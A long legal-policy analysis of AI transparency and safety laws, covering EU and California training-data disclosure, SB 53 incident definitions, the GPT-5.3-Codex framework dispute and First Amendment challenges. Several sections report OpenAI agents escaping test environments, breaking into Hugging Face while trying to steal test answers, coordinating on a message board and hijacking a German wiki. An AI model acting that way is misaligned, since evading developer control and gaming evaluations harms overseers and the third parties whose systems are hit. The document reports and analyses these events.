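| Treatment of robots.txt | Crawler "designed to respect" it | Respects it "where appropriate" | Common crawlers obey it when crawling automatically |
| Grades for transparency and usefulness | C+ and D+ | C and D+ | C+ and C |

None of the three names a website in the field for domains. Anthropic lists ".com, .org, and .net", which are endings that hundreds of millions of sites share. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl but not the version. In August 2026, the lab found that no provider in the industry had identified the specific sites it crawled. The lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and that Anthropic's summary would not help anyone find out whether the company had done so.

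The developers may have left the field vague because a list of domains could help competitors copy a training set and would help copyright owners identify potential claims. But the Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it settled on 10%, so developers who object to that level of detail are disagreeing with the template itself.

Other developers have filled it in. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded the five documents they could find in January 2026 against 242 criteria. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft had not labelled its document as an AI Act summary, and it answered a question about public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining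 to personal information".

These grades depend partly on judgment, since the researchers chose the weights and counted optional fields as mandatory. A good grade also doesn't always mean outsiders can check the data. Bria AI, which trains on licensed images, earned an A for usefulness partly because the template requires so little about licensed data. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the form is impossible to complete.

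By December 2026, the lab had found 80 summaries and believed that 46 models lacked one. It also cited a Euractiv report that the AI Office was investigating compliance. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but under the Commission's notice it cannot check whether particular works were in the training data.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data since January 2026. The law covers systems released since 2022. It doesn't use "publicly available" to describe training data, and instead asks for a "high-level summary" with twelve items:

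1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which ranges will do;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
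9. how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why;
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether it used synthetic data.

Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the legislature did not define "high-level". A company can therefore argue that a high-level account of its sources need only describe their types, although the first item looks as strict as anything in the European template. Davis+Gilbert add that the act sets no penalty of its own. Even so, xAI has sued to block it.

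"Publicly available" also affects item seven, because AB 2013 borrows its definition of personal information from the state's privacy act, which excludes publicly available information. A developer that trained on millions of people's open social media profiles might therefore truthfully answer that its datasets contained no personal information from those profiles.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long. It lists its sources as "publicly available data", data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. It also discloses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain", which would be true of nearly any large collection of text. Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's document as more structured and expects many other developers to base their own on these early examples. Thinking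 Machines Lab uses almost the same wording about copyright as OpenAI. Willison, a software developer who quoted that wording on a blog, found "almost nothing of interest" in the document.

The items on dates are more useful because they produce facts that people can compare. OpenAI told Californians that it started collecting data in about 2018. In its European summary, it said crawling started in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, OpenAI may have given the age of the oldest pages in one document and the start of its own collecting in the other. But an investigator now has a specific question to ask, which the phrase "publicly available data" would not have prompted.

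### Wording that exposes an omission

Suppose a developer trained a model on a newspaper's archive but didn't name the newspaper in its disclosures. The publisher couldn't tell from the phrase "publicly available data" whether its archive was used, because the phrase would be true either way. A list of the kinds of site the developer crawled has the same weakness, since "news" covers every newspaper.

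The publisher can check a list of the top 10% of domains against its server logs, which record how much each crawler downloaded. Anthropic publishes the internet addresses its crawlers use so that site owners can recognise them. If ClaudeBot downloaded 50 gigabytes from the newspaper, and the list omits the newspaper but includes sites that clearly hold much less, the publisher has grounds for a complaint. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the developer may have downloaded the articles without using them. The check also fails if the developer got the archive from someone else.

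The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, used stronger wording in its October 2024 definition of open-source AI. A developer need not release its training data, but must describe it in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must fully describe all the data, including data it can't share. It must also provide "a listing of all publicly available training data and where to obtain it", and a similar list of data available from third parties, including for a fee.

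Because the list must cover "all" such data, it is false if the developer leaves out even one small dataset. "Where to obtain it" also requires the fifth meaning, so an outsider can download the listed data and look for what is missing. If the model recites a long passage that appears in none of the listed datasets, the developer needs to explain where the passage came from.

This definition binds only those who want to call their model open source, and even they dispute it. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied an online forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. Some members insisted that an open-source model must come with its training data and code. Others were content with any release they could use, such as a model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

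Even a developer's promise to list all its training data is hard for outsiders to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between confirming that a developer used the data it disclosed and confirming that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder, because a tester has to know what to look for. A model can also learn from a text without reproducing it. When it does reproduce a passage, the source may still be unclear, because the same passage may appear in several datasets.

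Shen and colleagues describe another approach, in which an outsider submits a document and the developer says whether it was in the training data. The publisher wouldn't need a complete list, since it already knows which articles it owns. The European Parliament has gone further, calling for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). The Commission only recommends that developers answer such questions voluntarily, and only about domains missing from their lists. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI opposed requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data.

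A direct question is still useful only if the developer answers it honestly. In *Bartz*, much of the evidence about the pirate libraries came from records that Anthropic had to hand over in the lawsuit. A regulator could similarly use an investigative demand to search the developer's stored training files for a sample of the works it answered "no" about. The developer would then have to keep the files, or at least a searchable index of them, for as long as anyone might ask.

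## Catastrophic risk and safety incidents: thresholds that developers write

SB 53, California's main law on the most advanced AI models, defines the disasters it is meant to prevent but leaves each large developer to define the warning signs. These developers must publish their definitions in a safety framework, and since January 2026 it has been illegal for them to break their own frameworks.

### What the legislature defined

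SB 53, which appears in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning or other material changes. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 3 × 10^25 in a later stage that rewards good answers would qualify, although neither stage would exceed the threshold alone. The law would not cover a rival that built an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations.

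Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year.

A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

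- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded risks that come from information people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from software combined with a model, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

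A July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft with a threshold of 100 deaths, which legislators halved within weeks. The words "single incident" may matter as much as the number. If a model contributed to one death in each of 60 unrelated incidents, those deaths would not meet the definition, however foreseeable they were.

A "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

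1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
4. a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

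A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Under this definition, stealing a dangerous model's weights is not in itself reportable until someone gets hurt. The law's whistleblower section defines the same term to include thefts that cause only a loss of property. That section protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, so it could cover an engineer whose job is to prevent thefts that the company would not have to report.

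### What the developer has to define

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models. The most important subject is the set of thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set these thresholds or require anyone to approve them, so one developer might act when a model can find serious software flaws with an expert's help, and another only when the model can find them alone.

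The developer also decides how much a model has to change before it needs a new public report. The developer must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless it specifies "another reasonable schedule".

A developer must comply with the framework it publishes. The developer can change the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

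SB 53 bars all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from materially misleading claims about following their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, but that exemption doesn't extend to the duty to follow the framework, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework could still break the law.

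Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard might count as one violation, or as one for every day the model stays on sale.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The review does not have to cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the legislature might have to change those definitions without such a recommendation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing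 the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, which it did in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the act now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lowers the fines and omits third-party audits.

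New York also dropped a broader definition of an incident. According to Mondaq, the original term, "safety incident", included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting "other than at the request of a user" or a critical failure of technical controls. A near miss could qualify. The amended act uses California's term, "critical safety incident".

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the law covers developing a model as well as deploying one, and relies on annual third-party audits. If so, outside auditors will regularly see how a developer applies its own thresholds. Congress has passed no comparable law. After the July intrusion, Tech Policy Press reported that US lawmakers were proposing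 to make developers install a "kill switch", a term the law would need to define, for models that pose severe risks.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They divide each serious risk into measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. The developer then has to justify why a model in a given tier is safe enough to release. The code doesn't specify a number of deaths. It names four risks that every signatory must consider, including harmful manipulation, which is not among California's three kinds of conduct.

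| | California | New York, as amended | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it signed the code |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

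The European system depends less on the developer's wording than the table suggests. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the AI Office can demand further safeguards, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office could therefore reject a threshold it considers too lax. California's attorney general could sue a developer for ignoring its own threshold, but probably not for setting a lax one. But the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so it may settle many of these arguments in private.

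### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

In February 2026, OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

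OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the safety report published with the model that the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

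The Midas Project considered the "high" rating decisive, while OpenAI held that the outcome depended on the model's autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, didn't find them ambiguous.

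OpenAI complied with SB 53 if its framework had always included the second condition. If the safety report added that condition, OpenAI had arguably made a material change, which the law allows if the developer publishes the amended framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer could apparently drop a safeguard, release a model the same day and publish the change four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would be checking the release against an outdated framework.

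OpenAI could have prevented most of this dispute by writing "and" between the two conditions and by defining autonomy as, for example, completing half of a named set of tasks that each take a skilled person eight hours. The Midas Project might still have objected that eight hours was too long, but it could have asked for the test results.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding is publicly known. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so the Midas Project can't use them to get a court to decide what the framework meant. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the law required very little of OpenAI, because a developer can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

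### The July intrusion, category by category

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a security test. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow's office receives these reports, so his statement is the closest thing so far to an official interpretation of the law's definition of a reportable incident. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the intrusion would be reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law.

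The category for stolen or altered weights wouldn't fit even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights on Hugging Face's servers, because it requires death or injury and none is known to have resulted.

Harm from a catastrophic risk is a closer match, because the agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But the known damage is far below $1 billion. OpenAI's critics could argue that the law requires only some harm from a risk that might have become catastrophic. On that reading, an attack that could have cost $2 billion would be reportable even if someone stopped it after $10 million in damage. The word "materialization" supports the opposite reading, since a risk of a billion-dollar loss has hardly materialised if the loss is $10 million.

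Most people would say OpenAI lost control of its models. In their August letter, the Iowa Attorney General and fourteen others wrote that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but that didn't matter here because this category also requires death or injury.

The remaining category is deception, the only one that requires no harm. OpenAI could argue that its models got out by exploiting a software flaw, and that this isn't deception. But the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, which would have misled OpenAI about their abilities, and they coordinated on a message board without human involvement. The exemption for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this test was designed to elicit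 hacking. An enforcer would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law provides no baseline for measuring the increase.

OpenAI might also have argued that SB 53 defines incidents by what a "model" does, while the intruder was an agent, which consists of a model and the software that lets it act. Sun and colleagues would call this a system. The argument is weak because the legislature excluded combined software only where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

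The developer initially decides whether an incident qualifies. If it files a report, it must explain why the incident qualifies, but it has no duty to tell the state why it decided that an incident doesn't. The state learned of the July intrusion because the companies disclosed it.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. Both examples describe conduct, and the July intrusion fits both without a count of injuries or an estimate of damage. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such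 requirements would cost smaller developers more than they would cost OpenAI, but said they might still be necessary.

### Whether a model in testing is "on the market"

SB 53 covers unreleased models, but the EU's AI Act may not. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that raises this question.

Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when a company first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, as the safety organisation Apollo Research notes. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the largest confirmed role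 in the July intrusion to an "internal-only research model". Read literally, the Act might never apply to a model that its developer never offers to anyone.

The European Commission has given two answers about when its rules apply to a model. In September, it told Soares that developers' duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). A month later, a Commission official told Euronews that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which quotes the official in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this interpretation to lead to legal disputes.

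If the duties begin with training, OpenAI had to secure the isolated test environment before the test started. If they begin with the escape, OpenAI had to report what happened and limit the damage, but had no earlier duty under the Act to prevent it. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market".

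The Commission has at least two ways around it, one of which is its guidance on internal use. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* gives the example of a financial company whose staff use a model to prepare investment advice. Clients never use the model themselves, but it is essential to the service they receive, so it counts as placed on the market. A model that only helps employees write internal reports does not. The Commission could argue that a research model OpenAI uses to build its commercial products is more like the investment advice model, although helping to develop a product may not be the same as helping to deliver it.

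The Commission could also focus on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attorneys general described the agent as running on that model and an unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in the EU, the exclusion for pre-release testing would not cover it, and the Commission could pursue the model's role in the intrusion without deciding what the law requires of internal models.

Earlier escapes raise the same question about reporting. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and no measurable harm had emerged, so neither the code's five-day deadline nor its 15-day deadline clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not disclose when. Soares reports that in another case, OpenAI's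 models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software, and that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required. The Commission evidently doesn't think an escape during testing is always exempt. California's Office of Emergency Services had declined to treat a more serious escape as reportable, but its reason was the lack of injuries, not that the model was unreleased.

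### When developers change their thresholds

Developers were revising their safety frameworks before any law required them to have one. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under SB 53, a clause like that might let a developer weaken its safeguards and still comply with its framework, since the framework allows the change.

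In the same version, OpenAI defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53, passed five months later, sets the thresholds at 50 people and $1 billion. A model that could contribute to 200 deaths would pose a catastrophic risk under the California law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition. A developer subject to SB 53 therefore must check that its old thresholds are low enough for the statutory definition before publishing them.

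A developer can also keep a threshold but change the safeguards required when a model reaches it, which a comparison of thresholds alone would miss. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had a good reason, because stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder than stopping most outsiders. SB 53 would now require the company to publish a justification for such a change if it was material.

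Thresholds that developers write can still constrain them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could strengthen its security. It said the new safeguards caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules after the escapes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

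The published thresholds often need as much interpretation as the statutes. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model "high" if, among other things, it could automate whole cyberattacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Two security experts could run the same test and disagree about whether its target met that description. In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

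Aviation regulators can set numerical risk limits because they have decades of accident records, which AI developers lack. A developer that promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 100,000 could not prove it had kept the promise. But it would have to estimate how often a model at its threshold might cause a catastrophe, and an investigator could ask to see the calculation.

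## When a company may refuse to define its terms

A developer in the United States can sometimes refuse to define its terms. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it, and companies can rely on it too. X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, used it to defeat a California law that called for definitions.

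### X Corp. v. Bonta

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Twice a year, each company had to tell the state attorney general whether its terms of service defined certain kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and, if so, supply the definitions. It also had to describe its policies on each kind of content and report how many posts it had flagged and removed. A company that omitted or misrepresented material information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

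The law left companies to decide what to ban, and a company with no definition of extremism could say so. In December 2023, a federal judge refused to block the law, relying on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under the Zauderer test, the government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if this reasonably serves a substantial public interest and doesn't unduly burden speech. The judge thought a company's existing policy on hate speech was a fact about the company, even if hate speech itself is a controversial subject.

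The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision in September 2024. Its opinion, which FindLaw's *X Corp. v. Bonta* reproduces, has six steps:

1. A law that makes someone convey a particular message changes the content of their speech. It normally faces strict scrutiny, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.
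2. Commercial speech has less protection. Laws about it usually face intermediate scrutiny, and the lenient Zauderer test applies only to commercial speech.
3. AB 587's reports were not commercial speech. They weren't advertisements, and companies had no economic motive to write them. A product warning describes a transaction, but these reports also expressed a view about which content a company should define and ban.
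4. A company's terms of service may be commercial speech, but its opinions about them are different. Whether a post quoting campus protesters is hate speech, for example, is a political question.
5. It doesn't help that a company can report having no definition, because that answer also reveals a position on a contentious subject.
6. Strict scrutiny therefore applies, and the law probably fails it. California could have asked whether companies moderated certain kinds of content without asking for definitions, or required a sample of removed posts without reasons.

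The court didn't promise that either alternative would be lawful. California had not argued that AB 587 could survive strict scrutiny, so the case depended on whether the reports were commercial speech. California called the law a transparency measure that helped people choose a platform. The judges replied that requiring companies to disclose their managers' political affiliations might also help people choose, but that wouldn't make the disclosures commercial speech.

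The ruling is easier to defend when applied to a company whose rules never mention "extremism", because California was making that company sort its practices into the state's categories. It is harder to defend for a company that already publishes a definition of hate speech, which would only have had to copy that definition into a form.

California settled with X in early 2025. According to *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the state conceded that the provisions on definitions, related policies and flagged posts violated the First Amendment, and it paid X $345,576 in costs. X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Xed Out* reports that a final judgment in March 2025 permanently barred enforcement of the conceded provisions. Companies still have to post their terms of service and describe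 how they enforce them.

### Which AI terms look like facts

AB 587 used much the same technique as the FTC's 2025 order on companion chatbots, in which the FTC asked companies how they defined a chat session, though few people have political opinions about that definition. The table suggests how a court that followed *X Corp.* might treat a law requiring AI developers to publish various answers.

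| What the developer must publish | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| The share of 1,000 legal questions to which its model replied with a nonexistent case | Fact, because outsiders can check it |
| How many minutes of silence end a chat session | Fact about the company's own records |
| Loan approval rates for men and women with the same income and debts | Fact, although calling the difference "bias" may be opinion |
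| Whether it considers its model politically biased, and what it means by "biased" | Opinion |
| What it counts as "misinformation" when its chatbot refuses to answer | Opinion, as under AB 587 |
| What it counts as "harmful" | Closer to fact for instructions for making a bomb, and to opinion for jokes about religion |

A hallucination rate could become controversial if the test included disputed questions. For example, a developer can't mark an answer about the origin of Covid-19 as false without taking a position on where the virus came from. A legislature could avoid this by specifying a test on court citations or train times.

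Defining the term in the statute would not necessarily protect a law about "harmful" content. The Ninth Circuit objected in part because companies had to describe their practices "in language prescribed by the State", and a statutory definition of disinformation would prescribe even more of that language. Requiring a developer to publish its existing rules as written would be legally safer, since the court accepted that such documents may be commercial speech. The state could instead ask for a random sample of requests that the chatbot refused, so that readers could work out what the developer treats as harmful.

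The Ninth Circuit may be making a similar distinction between two California climate laws. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the court temporarily blocked a law on reporting climate-related financial risks but not one on reporting emissions. Estimating a risk takes more judgment than adding up emissions, though a temporary order is weak evidence of the final ruling.

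### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It published its own brief summary the next day. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

xAI compared AB 2013 to AB 587, arguing that both laws compelled speech. It also pointed to a legislative document that mentioned data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and claimed that California was trying to influence what its models say. According to the excerpts that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) prints, Bernal found that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from any legislator. The law itself doesn't ask about bias. Bernal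 thought it probably regulated commercial speech, because customers might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained its model on medical data.

Bernal was inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial. But the Supreme Court has rarely applied Zauderer outside cases about misleading advertising, so he used intermediate scrutiny, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point but had not shown that it was likely to. Evidence that customers get little from high-level summaries could still change the result.

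xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California replied in July that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the state, compares the summary to a list of ingredients. It notes that xAI had itself compared training data to ingredients at the hearing, when it was arguing that the data was secret.

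The brief also argues that AB 2013, unlike AB 587, doesn't make companies use the state's language. That isn't quite true, because developers must say whether their data includes "personal information" as California's privacy act defines it. But using this definition doesn't require a developer to take sides in a political dispute. xAI has a better argument about the two items that require an "intended purpose", because a purpose is harder to verify than a date. Even so, stating why a company removed duplicate web pages is very different from stating what it considers hate speech. The Knight Institute's page on the appeal, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), last updated over the summer, lists the case's status as "briefing ongoing".

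The appeal may depend on a case about drug prices. Oregon requires manufacturers to explain large price increases, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement as a regulation of commercial speech (Koh, 2025, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*). Explaining a price increase requires more opinion than listing datasets, so the ruling helps California. One judge dissented, and the manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In June 2026, the justices invited the federal government to give its view (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

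A broad victory for xAI could affect more than AB 2013. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) warns that xAI's arguments for narrowing *Zauderer* would also call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and disclosure rules in finance and public health.

### When the definition is a trade secret

xAI also relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argues that rivals could use details of its data to copy its models, while ordinary customers care only how well a model performs. It started building its datasets in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and AB 2013 has no procedure for keeping an item confidential.

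Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't identified one. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". To protect a secret, a company must describe it specifically enough for a court to recognise it, though it can usually ask to do so under seal.

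The vagueness of "high-level summary" helps California here. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries, and that if the attorney general accepts them, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable. But accepting them would mean that five paragraphs like OpenAI's are enough, and the public would get little information.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. Oregon's drug law also lets companies withhold them, though in a different way, and by May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. The state can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but Koh notes that it had never published anything a manufacturer had claimed as one. An AI developer with a similar exemption could claim that its test for "hallucination" was secret and publish only the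 resulting rate.

### Relevance, burden and retaliation

Investigators have more freedom than legislatures to ask what a company meant. They usually question one company about its own products, and often keep the answers confidential. If a developer advertised a chatbot as "safe for teens" and an investigator asks what "safe" meant, the question is about an advertisement, the clearest example of commercial speech.

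The ordinary limits on investigative demands are also loose. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a dispute over reports that the FTC had ordered from salt producers, the Supreme Court required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be "too indefinite", and that the information be reasonably relevant. OpenAI might argue that Alabama's undefined phrase "safety or security" is too indefinite, but OpenAI uses those words itself.

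A company can also object that a demand is too burdensome, though US courts generally expect it to show that complying would seriously disrupt its business. A company can state in one sentence after how many minutes a chat session ends, but recounting three years of complaints under a new definition might take months. It therefore has a better case for refusing the recount than for refusing the definition.

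Retaliation is a stronger objection. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, had reported that companies' ads on X appeared next to antisemitic posts. In 2025, the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, the FTC sought, among other things, all communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation. It also demanded the group's studies of digital advertising, with "all data sets and code" needed to replicate them.

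Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 a district court blocked the demand, finding that the FTC had probably issued it to punish the group for its reporting. In October, the appeals court refused to lift the injunction. *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that one of the three judges dissented, calling the evidence of retaliation "sparse", and that the FTC warned of damage to government investigations generally.

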